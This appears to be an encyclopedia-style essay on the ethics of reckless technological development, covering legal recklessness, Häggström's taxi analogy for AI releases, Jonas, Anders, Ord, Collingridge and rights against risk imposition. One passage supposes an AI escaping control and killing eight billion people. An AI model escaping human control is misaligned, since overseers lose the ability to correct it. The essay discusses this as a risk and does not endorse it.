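# The ethics of reckless technological development

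## What it means to call technological development reckless

The ethics of reckless technological development concerns the charge that people who rush to develop a dangerous technology act wrongly, even if the technology turns out well. Critics have made this charge against the makers of nuclear weapons, biologists who experiment on dangerous pathogens and companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026 it also came from inside the AI industry, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Defenders of speed reply that every useful technology has endangered somebody, and that delay also harms people. Part of the dispute is about what "reckless" means. In everyday speech it can mean little more than "faster than the speaker would like", but lawyers and philosophers define it more strictly.

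In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a passenger in a taxi with two close family members. A canal bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver, annoyed at the delay, offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. The passenger declines, as almost anyone would. Suppose the driver jumps anyway and the car lands undamaged. Most people would still call the driver reckless, even though everyone got home safely and sooner.

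### The four elements

Criminal law defines recklessness precisely. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for US state legislatures, a reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and in doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Other legal systems have similar definitions. Australian federal law, as set out in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in Australia and other common law jurisdictions*, also requires that the person be aware of a substantial risk and that taking it be unjustifiable. The English test, which appears in the Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, does not require the risk to be substantial. A person is reckless if they were aware of a risk and taking it was unreasonable in the circumstances they knew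 about.

In simplified legal terms, recklessness means choosing to go ahead while aware of a substantial risk to others, when the risk is not justified and one could have acted otherwise.

Whether a risk is substantial depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The American code sets no percentage threshold. A 1% chance of denting a bumper is part of ordinary driving, but a 1% chance of killing four people is enormous by traffic standards.

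A person is aware of a danger if it has crossed their mind. After *R v Caldwell* in 1981, English courts could find a defendant reckless for creating an obvious risk without ever having thought about it. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in 2003 in *R v G*, an arson case, reasoning that it was unjust to convict people, especially children, for missing a risk that someone else would have noticed. Legal scholars still disagree about exactly which facts a reckless person must have in mind. But a person who is aware of a risk can be reckless even if they sincerely think it worth taking. The book chapter *Recklessness* describes an agent who takes a risk that seems reasonable to her but unreasonable to reasonable people, and she can be reckless under the English test. This matters a good deal for technology because people who run dangerous projects usually believe in them.

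An act is not reckless merely because it endangers others. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an essay in favour of building advanced AI, notes that a person who drives to work may run somebody over and a person who stops to chat may pass on the flu. For the same reason, the *Model Penal Code* requires that the risk be "unjustifiable". Its Reporter, or chief drafter, gave the example of a surgeon who performs an operation that will probably kill the patient but reasonably believes that the patient has no safer chance. In a passage reprinted in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, the Reporter tells juries to weigh how grave and likely the danger was, what the person was trying to do, and what the person knew. He then concedes that no statement of the final judgement avoids begging the question, so the jury has to decide. Moral philosophers cannot leave the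 decision to a jury, and much of the ethics of risk is an attempt to explain what makes a risk unjustifiable without begging the question.

The remaining element is choice. Under the *Model Penal Code*, people are not guilty because of reflexes, convulsions or movements during sleep, though they sometimes can be for failing to do something they were physically able to do. A taxi driver whose brakes have failed is not reckless for rolling onto the bridge. A company usually has more options than a driver. It can cancel a project, slow it down or spend another year on tests.

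### Negligence, accident and reasonable risk

The verdict on the taxi driver would be different if the facts were different. If the driver is reading a message and never sees the bridge rise, the passengers are in just as much danger, but the driver's fault is negligence, which means creating an unjustified risk that one should have noticed but did not. If the bridge is down, the signal is green and a tyre that passed inspection the day before bursts, the crash is an accident and may be no one's fault. If a passenger is bleeding to death and the only hospital is on the far bank, the jump may be a reasonable risk.

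*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), a paper on what companies that use AI can be said to know, distinguishes recklessness from negligence for software. A company is reckless if it runs a system despite clear evidence that the system is unreliable, or if it uses one for high-stakes purposes without any validation procedure. The paper's example of negligence is a medical diagnosis tool whose makers trained it mainly on data from one demographic group. The case of the unvalidated system suggests that the awareness required for recklessness can be quite general, since the company knows that it hasn't checked the system but doesn't know what in particular will fail.

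Blame tends to rise with awareness. When an American statute names no mental state, the *Model Penal Code* makes recklessness enough for guilt, but not negligence. Harming someone on purpose, or with practical certainty that harm will result, is more serious than either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of throwing a brick from a tall building. Throwing it at a person is morally different from throwing it without checking whether anyone is below, and a calculation of probabilities does not obviously capture the difference. Critics of hasty development accuse technologists of failing to check for dangers or of going ahead despite knowing about them, but generally not of intending harm.

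### Unknown odds and lucky escapes

In the taxi story the chance of a crash is exactly 1% because Häggström stipulates it. Decision theorists use *risk* for danger with known or well-estimated probabilities, and *uncertainty* when the probabilities are missing or only partly known, as when a forecaster can say only that the chance of rain is between 10% and 40%. Strictly, only idealised dice and coins have known odds, so people make almost all real decisions under uncertainty, and treating one as a decision under risk is a simplification. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this simplification works better for an old component, whose failure rate engineers can take from long records of its use, than for a new type, for which they have only experts' estimates that need continual revision.

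Estimates of the danger from AI are closer to the case of the new component. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, says that many people put the chance of human extinction from future advances in AI at around 10%. That figure summarises opinions and is not based on a record of past trials.

In phrases such as "substantial risk" and "risk imposition" (exposing other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs), "risk" keeps its broader everyday sense, which covers danger with or without known odds. Uncertainty therefore does not rule out recklessness. Someone who throws a brick without looking does not know the chance that a pedestrian is underneath, and that ignorance is part of the complaint against them. Uncertainty does make it harder to prove that the risk was substantial, and easier for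 each side to accuse the other of guessing.

Nor does recklessness require that anybody come to harm. Suppose, to take another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a bridge must carry one very heavy load and has a 50% chance of collapsing unless someone reinforces it. Nobody does, and the bridge holds. A theory that judged decisions by their actual results would have to approve of this one, which few people can bring themselves to do. Legislators have sided with the few people's critics here: under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Recklessly endangering another person*, it is a crime to act recklessly in a way that "places or may place" someone in danger of death or serious injury, and the Hawaii State Legislature's *Reckless endangering in the second degree* creates a similar offence. Neither requires an injury. People have to choose on the evidence they have at the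 time, and the outcome is not yet part of it. (Whether the outcome should affect how much blame they get afterwards is the separate problem of moral luck.)

The same reasoning applies when the danger turns out never to have existed. Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project wondered whether the blast might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Most thought it very unlikely. Three of them studied the question, and Häggström notes that their report, dated 1946, still called further work "highly desirable". Physicists now know that ignition was impossible, but the people in charge in 1945 did not, so the later discovery cannot vindicate them. This does not show that they were reckless, because they had examined the danger and judged it tiny, and they were fighting a war.

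A moral charge of recklessness does not depend on a conviction in court. *The AI x-risk lawsuit waiting to happen*, a LessWrong post by a writer who disclaims any legal training, considers whether existing endangerment laws could apply to AI developers. It concludes that this would be hard to establish in the United States, because courts there are used to stopping behaviour that resembles what has killed people before, such as firing guns towards houses, and are reluctant to speculate about what might kill people for the first time. New technologies have few precedents almost by definition, so an absence of prosecutions is weak evidence that their developers are behaving well.

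### What makes a technology powerful

Here, a technology counts as powerful when its effects reach very many people, are hard or impossible to reverse, and fall on people who had no part in the decision to develop it.

*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) distinguishes individual from collective dangers. Nanoparticles in sunscreen mostly threaten the person who wears it, while a nuclear meltdown threatens a whole region at once. Hawaii's legislators drew a similar distinction in criminal law, making reckless endangerment a felony when the offender uses means capable of widespread destruction and a misdemeanour otherwise.

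The effects of a technology are hard to reverse partly because people often learn about them late. David Collingridge, a theorist of technology whom van de Poel discusses, described this as a dilemma of control. People can still reshape a technology while it is new, but they do not yet know how it will affect society, and by the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Some physical effects also last a very long time. Nuclear waste needs safe storage for up to 10,000 years, and nobody has experience of storing it for that long. The extreme case is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects, because no one could correct the mistake afterward.

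Van de Poel regards the introduction of any technology with little operating history as a social experiment. Google Glass, a pair of computerised spectacles, was one, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. The subjects are the people who live in the society where the technology is introduced, and often nobody has asked them.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the fundamental danger of superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task) is the power it would confer, including the power to make other dangerous technologies more easily. On that view, building a superintelligence could be reckless even if it obeyed its makers perfectly.

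### From the taxi to an AI model

A driver who jumps a lifting bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car, meets all four elements of recklessness. The risk is substantial, and three of the four people who could die are passengers. The driver can see the bridge lifting and so is aware of the danger. Saving five minutes does not justify the risk, and the driver could brake instead. The driver would also die in a crash, but that is no defence, because the driver has no right to risk the passengers' lives.

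Häggström sets this beside the choice that faced Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, in August 2025: whether to release a new model, GPT-5. In both cases the purpose is benign and the worst outcome is far worse than the hoped-for outcome is good. He then lists three differences:

- The taxi story comes with a known probability of disaster, while nobody has a reliable one for a new AI model.
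- The stakes are vastly greater with AI, on both sides. GPT-5 might do a great deal of good for many millions of customers, and an AI that escaped control might kill eight billion people.
- The driver asks the passengers for permission. Altman has asked few or none of the people whose lives are at stake.

Häggström thinks all three differences make the duty of restraint stronger for Altman than for the driver, but his argument is better for some than for others. An unknown probability could as easily be below 1% as above it, so the first difference favours restraint only when combined with his further claim that developers bear the burden of showing that the danger is small. The larger stakes include larger possible benefits, so they favour restraint only if the possible harm grows faster than the possible benefit as one moves from one taxi ride to the whole planet. It plausibly does, because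 the possible harm includes extinction. The missing permission is hard to count in a developer's favour, although Häggström doubts that the medical model of individual consent can work for eight billion people.

OpenAI released GPT-5 the day after the date on Häggström's paper, and no catastrophe followed. As with the unreinforced bridge, that does not settle whether the decision was sound. But it is unclear whether the decision to judge is the release itself or the continued development of AI. Häggström puts the danger from continued development well into double-digit percentages and offers no estimate for GPT-5 alone. A critic could be right that the whole course of development is reckless but wrong to say the same of any particular release.

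### The argument in general form

Häggström concludes that what the leading AI companies are doing is "morally impermissible". The general form of the argument, which applies to a weapon or an engineered virus as well as an AI model, is as follows.

1. Developing the technology in the present way exposes other people to a substantial risk of grave harm.
2. The developers are aware of that risk.
3. Neither the expected benefits nor anything else justifies imposing it.
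4. The developers could stop, slow down or take more care, and they go ahead regardless.
5. To go ahead while aware of a substantial and unjustified risk to others is reckless.
6. It is wrong to act recklessly, whether or not harm follows.
7. Therefore the developers act wrongly, even if nothing goes wrong.

Premise 5 only restates the definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to deny one of the other premises. Experts disagree sharply about whether premise 1 holds for AI. Nielsen thinks some of them reject it for a bad reason: they find rogue machines implausible and overlook what people might do with AI's power.

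Premise 2 is the easiest to support, at least for the heads of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models. Häggström points out that Altman has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us", that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent, and that both signed a public statement on extinction risk in 2023. The premise is harder to support for an engineer who works on one component and has never thought much about the risk. If it fails for that engineer, the charge is reduced from recklessness to negligence.

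Most of the dispute concerns premise 3. A developer can grant that the danger is real and known, but still argue that the risk is worth taking because the technology might cure diseases, or because a less careful rival would otherwise build it. Critics of premise 4 also point to the rival, since stopping may not seem like an alternative if the technology arrives anyway. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". In effect, they wanted developers to make premises 1 and 3 false before continuing.

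Fewer people oppose Premise 6. Someone who judges acts only by their actual results will reject it, and will then have to approve of the decision to leave the bridge unreinforced.

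## Why greater power is thought to bring new duties

Some philosophers hold that people's duties grow with their power, and that this power has lately grown much faster than their judgement. They think hurried technological development is worse than a series of isolated bad decisions like that of the taxi driver who jumps the bridge, because it comes from a fault of character, such as impatience or an unwillingness to think about distant effects. They would object to the habit of gambling even if a particular gamble had good odds. Several of them attribute the fault to a whole civilisation and not just to individual engineers.

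Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a German-born Jewish philosopher, gave the fullest version of the argument. He studied with Martin Heidegger, left Germany in 1933 and later fought the Nazis in the British army.

### Jonas on the reach of action

*Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1972), a lecture published as an article in 1973, begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*. The chorus marvels at man, who ploughs the earth and nets fish from the sea, but the plough leaves the earth "unwearied". Jonas thinks the Greeks took for granted that people could take what they wanted from nature without changing it. Moral questions arose only inside the city, between people who lived at the same time and usually near each other.

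Jonas finds the same assumption in "love thy neighbour", in the golden rule and in Kant's instruction never to treat a person merely as a means. Each concerns someone living at the same time as the agent. Following such rules takes little expertise, and Kant said that people need no science to know how to be honest and good. People also did not blame anyone for the remote effects of a well-meant, carefully performed act. They could not see far ahead, but this mattered less because they could do little harm at a distance.

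Modern technology ended that balance. Its effects can spread across the planet, last for generations and be impossible to reverse. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that earlier actions have changed, and past experience is a poor guide. Jonas's main evidence is that people discovered nature's vulnerability only by damaging it. Because the damage comes from the combined actions of very many people, he addresses his ethics to public policy more than to private conduct.

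Jonas concludes that people have a duty to learn what their actions will do, and that this knowledge must match the scale of the actions. He also thinks they will partly fail, because people know more about how to build things than about how to predict the results. They must therefore admit how little they know and treat their ignorance as a reason for restraint, which he calls "second best to the possession of wisdom itself".

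This makes it harder to distinguish recklessness from negligence. A developer who never thought about a danger is ordinarily negligent at most. If Jonas is right, a developer who knows that nobody can foresee a product's effects knows enough that not knowing the specific dangers is no excuse. But almost every invention has unforeseen effects, many of them harmless, so knowing this is not enough to condemn a project. It also matters how bad and how lasting the unforeseen effects could be.

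Jonas's new imperative is to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He leaves the old rules in place for everyday dealings and adds this one to cover a case that Kant's test misses. Kant asked whether one could will the principle of one's action as a universal law without contradicting oneself. Jonas points out that one can will, without contradiction, that the present generation live splendidly and that humanity then end. The duty to keep humanity going must therefore rest on something other than consistency.

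Jonas uses the word "genuine" because he thinks survival is not enough. He asks whether schools might drug children into wanting to learn, or whether doctors might pacify aggressive people with electrodes in the brain. Even a cure for ageing troubles him, because a world without death would have no room for births, and nobody would see things for the first time. A technology could therefore violate the imperative by working exactly as intended. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, notes that the transhumanist philosopher Nick Bostrom criticises Jonas as a conservative. People who would welcome a longer life can also fairly ask who decided which kind of human life is genuine.

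Jonas also explains why a civilisation would hurry to develop technology. Tools once served limited needs, and people could stop once they had met them. He thinks modern people have come to see technical advance as humanity's vocation. He remarks that nothing "entraps like success", because each success brings prestige and creates an artificial environment that takes further invention to manage.

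### The heuristics of fear

Jonas reworked the essay as the opening chapter of *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. The book's best-known proposal is a "heuristics of fear", which treats fear as a rough method of discovery. Jonas thinks people recognise an evil more readily than a good, and often learn what they value when something threatens it. A reader who recoils from the drugged and contented citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* may discover a belief about human dignity they had never put into words.

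*Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) explains how the fear Jonas describes differs from ordinary fright. Thomas Hobbes built his politics on the fear of violent death, which people feel without any training, but hardly anyone is naturally afraid for strangers who will live in three hundred years. Jonas therefore says people have a duty to use the best science they have to work out what could happen to those strangers, and a further duty to educate themselves until the thought moves them.

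When forecasts conflict, Jonas gives the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss because the stakes are enormous and predictions are weak. He justifies this rule with the axiom that no one may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole, so it does not forbid every technology that someone can imagine ending in disaster. A forecast that a new drug will harm some patients, for example, would not trigger it. Within its narrow scope, the rule is stricter than the precautionary principle, which Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, describes as open to adjustment when scientists learn more.

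The rule is little help when both courses might end in disaster. Research on dangerous viruses is risky, but a government that bans it may leave its people without a vaccine in a terrible pandemic. Past warnings are also hard to learn from. Jonas writes of alarmists that "To have been wrong may be their merit", because the warning may have averted the disaster. That is true of some warnings, but an alarmist whose disaster was never coming could say the same, and Jonas's remark gives no way to tell the two cases apart.

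Franzini Tibaldeo stresses that Jonas called fear "an extremely useful first word" in ethics, not the last one. Jonas also admitted that his emphasis was one-sided. Dinneen points out that he defended it with Aristotle's advice to lean away from the fault to which one is more prone. By this reasoning, people in an overconfident age should practise fear. But someone who thinks that the present age is too timid, about nuclear power for instance, can use the same advice to recommend boldness.

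### From facts about life to duties

In 1972 Jonas said he got stuck looking for a foundation for his new ethics, and in the book he tries to find one in biology. Unlike a stone, an organism has to keep replacing its own material or die, so even a very simple organism is in a sense striving to continue. Jonas infers that purposes exist in nature, outside human minds. He then claims that the capacity to have purposes is good in itself, and that what is good in itself ought to exist. Humans can now destroy life on a huge scale, and only they can take responsibility for it, so the claim that life ought to exist becomes a claim about what humans ought to do. His favourite example is a newborn baby. He thinks anyone who sees it breathing knows that somebody ought to look after it.

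Many philosophers since David Hume have denied that anyone can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. The weak step here is the claim that having purposes is good. Biologists can establish that organisms struggle to survive, but not that the struggle is valuable, and malaria parasites struggle too. Guillaume thinks instead that Jonas does not slip from facts to values, because his argument is about values from the beginning, but that he fails to establish the rational metaphysics it needs. Jonas half conceded the point in an endnote that Dinneen discusses, where he calls his axiom "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem" because it exploits a preference that his readers already have.

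The philosopher Strachan Donnelley defends Jonas in the Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility*. He argues that people know from their own experience that purposes are real, and that since people evolved within nature, their purposes cannot have come from outside it. He says critics who dismiss this experience as mere intuition are assuming a rival, disputed philosophy. This is a fair reply to someone who denies that purposes exist in nature, but it is less effective against someone who accepts that organisms have purposes and asks why anyone else should promote them.

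Jonas's example of a newborn does not establish a duty to ensure that future people exist. Almost everyone agrees that somebody must care for a newborn, but the newborn already exists. Jonas says that the responsibility is to "the idea of Man" and not to future individuals, which raises the question of how anyone can wrong an idea.

Jonas tries to derive duties from facts about life, and the derivation probably fails. This weakens his practical conclusions less than one might expect, because anyone who already thinks human extinction would be terrible can adopt his imperative as a premise. But the imperative is then hard to keep absolute. If humanity's survival is one very great good among others, a large enough benefit could in principle justify a tiny risk to it, which Jonas's axiom does not allow.

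### Whether Jonas favours authoritarian rule

Jonas doubted that democracies could obey his imperative. Elected governments answer to living voters and, as Jonas put it in 1972, "The non-existent has no lobby". In the book he considers a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights". He also wonders whether its rulers might need to make people accept austerity through a noble lie, Plato's term for a falsehood told for the public good.

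The sociologist Daniel Chernilo argues in the book chapter *Responsibility* that Jonas preferred a benevolent technocracy and was wrongly impressed by central planning in socialist states. Dinneen thinks that the passages about tyranny are themselves an exercise in the heuristics of fear. On his reading, Jonas describes the regime people may end up needing if they don't restrain themselves, in the hope that they will. Franzini Tibaldeo likewise thinks that Jonas mentions eco-tyranny only as something to avoid. This reading is attractive but a little too kind to Jonas, who did not rule out compulsion. He also wrote that the solution should come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary".

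A better defence is that the imperative itself rules out permanent tyranny, because it protects genuine human life, which for Jonas includes the freedom to take responsibility. Tyranny is also objectionable on practical grounds, since rulers who silence their critics are slow to hear about their own mistakes. In 1986, the Soviet authorities at first concealed the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant from their own citizens.

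Chernilo has another objection, which would apply even in a perfect democracy. Some people alive today may be unable to live decently without using up resources that later generations will want. If nobody may sacrifice the future, it is unclear how much anyone may ask of poor people today. Jonas speaks of humanity as a single whole, so he says little about how living people should divide the burden.

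### Power, imagination and moral capacity

Jonas feared that people could not foresee what they were doing, but Günther Anders (1902–1992), another student of Heidegger who fled the Nazis, thought that they might know perfectly well and still be unable to take it in.

Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, explains the central idea of Anders's 1956 book, *The Obsolescence of the Human*, which is that technology has vastly expanded the human capacity to make things but left other capacities roughly where they were. Anders called this mismatch the "Promethean gap", after the Titan who gave fire to humankind. It separates making from imagining, doing from feeling, knowledge from conscience, and machines from the weaker human bodies that have to work with them. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders (1957) writes that a person can repent one murder and can perhaps imagine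 ten, but that to destroy a hundred thousand people "causes no difficulties whatsoever". If he is right, awareness of a danger, which recklessness requires, may do very little to restrain anyone.

In a passage that the website Aphelis reproduces, Anders says that the people who control the bomb are as incompetent as everybody else, and that this is not their fault. This makes it harder to call haste a vice, since people are not usually to blame for limits they cannot help. Anders answered that they can practise what Schraube calls "moral imagination". The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his instruction that one's first thought on waking should be "Atom". People would then be at fault for refusing to make the effort.

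Anders is probably right that people cannot feel a hundred thousand deaths as they feel one, but feeling is not the only restraint. Aircraft engineers work to strict limits on failure rates, which can protect passengers whom the engineers never picture. Dawsey objects on political grounds that by blaming a weakness all humans share, Anders draws attention away from capitalists, workers and the competition for profit. Anders said it would be absurd to distinguish a middle-class atom bomb problem from a proletarian one. He was right that the bomb would kill people of every class, but very few people of any class have had a say in whether to build it.

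The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu give an evolutionary explanation of a similar gap in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). For most of their history, humans lived in small groups with simple tools, and their moral feelings suit that life. They care most about kin and neighbours, give little weight to the distant future, and feel responsible mainly for harms they cause directly. These limits were tolerable when one person could kill only a few others. Persson and Savulescu add that it is generally easier to harm people than to help them to the same degree. Almost any driver could kill several pedestrians in a moment, for example, but few will ever have the chance to save as many lives. As technology gives each person more power, the damage a small group could inflict becomes enormous.

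Persson and Savulescu conclude that moral capacity has to catch up with technological power. They want researchers to look for drugs or genetic treatments that would make people more altruistic and fair, because moral education works slowly. The philosopher John Harris objected that such treatments could take away the freedom to do wrong, and that without this freedom there is no virtue in doing right. Persson and Savulescu reply that people who are kind by nature are no less free than anyone else. They acknowledge a more practical difficulty, which is that people with supposedly inadequate morals would have to use the treatments wisely. The treatments would also be an ambitious new technology for altering human beings, the kind that worried Jonas.

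Technology may also have improved people's morals. Cheap printing and then broadcasting let people learn about the suffering of strangers, and rich societies can afford to relieve more of it. Persson and Savulescu accept that there has been moral progress but think it has been too slow. According to Dinneen, Jonas thought that devotion to truth could make scientists better people, and that technology had both good and bad moral effects on the public. Technology has also extended foresight, since climate scientists could forecast very little without satellites and computers.

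All this counts against the idea that power must always grow faster than judgement. But the danger remains, because when a few people can do immense harm, their conduct matters more than average morals. One careless laboratory might start a pandemic even if most people had become kinder.

### Can a civilisation be imprudent?

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), compares humanity to an adolescent. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000. On the scale of an eighty-year human life, humanity is sixteen, and strong enough to get into serious trouble. Ord proposes judging humanity by the virtues we hope for in a person, such as patience and prudence, and finds it badly lacking. He estimates that humanity spends more each year on ice cream than on making sure that its technologies do not destroy it. He attributes the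 problem to a lack of wisdom rather than to technology itself. Dario Amodei has since also written of a technological adolescence.

But humanity is unlike an imprudent teenager, who has one mind that could have decided otherwise and who will suffer the consequences later in life. Humanity consists of governments, firms and billions of individuals, who may each act sensibly from their own point of view and still produce a terrible result together. The people who suffer for one generation's haste may also belong to a later one, which makes the fault look more like injustice than imprudence.

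Ord's description of humanity as imprudent works better as shorthand for saying that its institutions lead to the choices an imprudent person would make. People talk about companies in the same way, but a company has a board that can decide to be more careful, and humanity has no equivalent. The philosopher Virginia Held suggested a partial answer to this problem in 1970. Suppose strangers in an underground carriage see one passenger attack another, and together they could easily stop him. They cannot excuse themselves by saying that they were not an organised group, because they ought to have organised. Likewise, people's failure to create a body that could decide for humanity may be part of what they have done wrong. But passengers can organise in seconds, while eight billion people would need treaties, so the criticism applies mainly to governments and others with the power to begin organising.

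### The Collingridge dilemma

Jonas, Anders and Ord all want people to think harder about the future, but David Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would be enough. He argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people tend to learn what a technology does only once it has become hard to change, a problem he called the dilemma of control. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time exhaust fumes and congestion were obvious problems, people had arranged their homes and jobs around the car.

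Haste makes the dilemma worse because people come to depend on a technology sooner when it spreads faster, while some of its effects take just as long to appear. This shortens, and may eliminate, the period when people know enough to act and can still do so easily. That is a reason to go slowly even without predicting a particular disaster. Going slowly has a limit, though, because some effects appear only when many people use a technology, and longer laboratory testing will not reveal them.

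Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find and correct cheaply. He was wary of projects with large units, long construction times and high capital costs, such as nuclear power stations, where an error may take years to discover and be very expensive to correct. For most technologies this is better advice than acting on the worst forecast, since people can also discover benefits that the pessimists missed. But it fails when a single mistake would be irreversible. People developing a technology that might cause extinction therefore have to rely on forecasts, however poor, and decide which to believe.

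## When exposing others to risk wrongs them

The taxi driver who jumps the bridge and lands safely has injured nobody, so anyone who thinks he wronged his passengers has to explain how. On one view, exposing people to danger wrongs them in itself. On another, danger matters only because of the harm it may bring, and the driver's mistake was to take a risk whose expected harm outweighed its expected benefit. Oberdiek (2017) notes in *Imposing Risk* that people create most modern risks and impose them on others, so the question arises for nearly every technology. If the second view is right, a developer can justify imposing a risk by showing that the total benefits are large enough. But if each endangered person has a complaint of their own, benefits to other people may not answer it.

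### Adding up probability and harm

Expected-value consequentialists take the second view. They multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add the results, and recommend the act with the best total. Professional risk analysts do similar arithmetic. Hansson (2004) notes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that in their field "risk" usually means the probability of an unwanted event multiplied by a measure of how bad it would be.

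In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy (1997) gives a case where this arithmetic works well. A man wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, one neighbour faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people each face a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. Each person by the river faces a smaller risk than the neighbour by the pond, but using the river is far worse overall because the expected number of deaths is 1, compared with 0.00001 for the pond.

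The same method explains why the taxi driver acted badly even though he landed safely: the risk was not worth taking when he took it. It also does not forbid ordinary driving, because a small benefit is enough to outweigh a tiny risk.

The expected-value view is weak because it ignores who bears the risk. Suppose the man could instead use a disposal method that is certain to kill one particular person and nobody else. The expected number of deaths is again one, so if the costs are equal, the view implies that this method is exactly as bad as using the river. Many people think it is worse. An expected-value theorist would also let a factory endanger the people downstream whenever its customers elsewhere gained enough, even if those downstream gained nothing. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, proposes that analysts first identify who faces the risk, who benefits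 and who decides, and then look for troubling combinations of these roles.

Consequentialists can reply that caring more about a known victim is a bias, and another of Hansson's examples gives them some support. Three chemicals each make five people in a thousand ill. The first causes a liver cancer that hardly anyone gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from ten to fifteen, and nobody can tell which five patients it harmed. The third raises lung cancer cases from 100 to 105, which researchers cannot distinguish from chance. The suffering is about as great in all three cases, and Hansson thinks it is hard to justify giving unidentified victims less protection.

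### Rights and the paralysis problem

If people have rights against harm, they plausibly also have rights against the risk of it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a risk can be and still violate such a right, but he could not find a principled answer. He considered a cutoff based on expected harm, so that even a small probability of a grave harm would violate the right. But in the natural-rights tradition, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so the tradition has no minimum size for certain harms from which to derive a cutoff for risky acts.

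If people have a right against every risk, however small, and violating a right is always wrong, then almost everything we do is wrong. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, calls this the "Paralysis Problem". Driving would be wrong because it puts pedestrians at risk. Making toast would be wrong too, because it carries a minute risk of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, as Smith points out in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*.

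One solution is to say that people have a right only against high risks. Judith Jarvis Thomson doubted that this would work. In an example from *The Realm of Rights* (1990), a landowner throws a log onto a highway, and a man who walks there every morning sees it in time. He might have bruised himself, broken an arm or broken his neck, so there is no single harm whose probability one could compare with a threshold. It is also unclear whether the landowner violated the rights of a resident who was in Hong Kong that day but might have flown home and tripped.

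Thomson concludes that imposing a risk can be wrong without violating anyone's right. Playing Russian roulette on a man who never finds out is wrong because it puts him in great danger, and she thinks no further explanation is needed. Her view avoids the paralysis that would follow if every risk violated someone's right, but Smith thinks it leaves out that the man could use force to stop the game and the state could punish the player afterwards. These are typical signs that somebody's rights are at stake.

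A right against high risks also gives the wrong result in McCarthy's case. If the neighbour's 1 in 100,000 risk from the pond is above the threshold and each person's 1 in 1,000,000 risk from the river is below it, using the pond violates the neighbour's right but using the river violates nobody's. The polluter would then have a reason to choose the river, even though he will probably kill someone by using it.

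McCarthy therefore accepts a right against every risk, however small, and denies that rights are absolute. Suppose someone suddenly needs a little of a drug to survive, and the owner, who has plenty, is away on holiday. Taking the drug infringes the owner's right but is permissible. McCarthy thinks imposing a risk can be permissible in the same way, with greater risks needing stronger justification. The pleasure of a country drive can justify a minute risk to people near the road, but speeding needs a stronger reason, such as an injured passenger. Exposing someone to high levels of radiation without their consent is normally impermissible, whatever the benefits.

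Smith has two objections to McCarthy's view. First, if somebody's wish for toast can outweigh a neighbour's right, the right seems to be worth little. Second, McCarthy has to explain why it is permissible to take a Sunday drive that carries a one-in-a-million risk of killing a neighbour, but not to play Russian roulette on the neighbour with a million-chambered gun for equal pleasure. McCarthy suggests that the player's intentions make the difference. But Smith imagines a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play only because somebody has offered him toast, and who still acts terribly.

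Smith's own answer is that people have a right against risks whose harm would be a *normal* outcome, meaning one that would need no special explanation. If the gun fires, no special explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If making toast kills a neighbour, there must have been faulty wiring, a gas leak or something similar. This distinguishes the two cases, but it works less well for complex technology. A chemical plant might have so many parts that some failure is quite likely, even though each possible failure would need its own explanation. Smith allows that people might also have a right against highly probable harm, which would help with such a plant but bring back the question of where to put the threshold.

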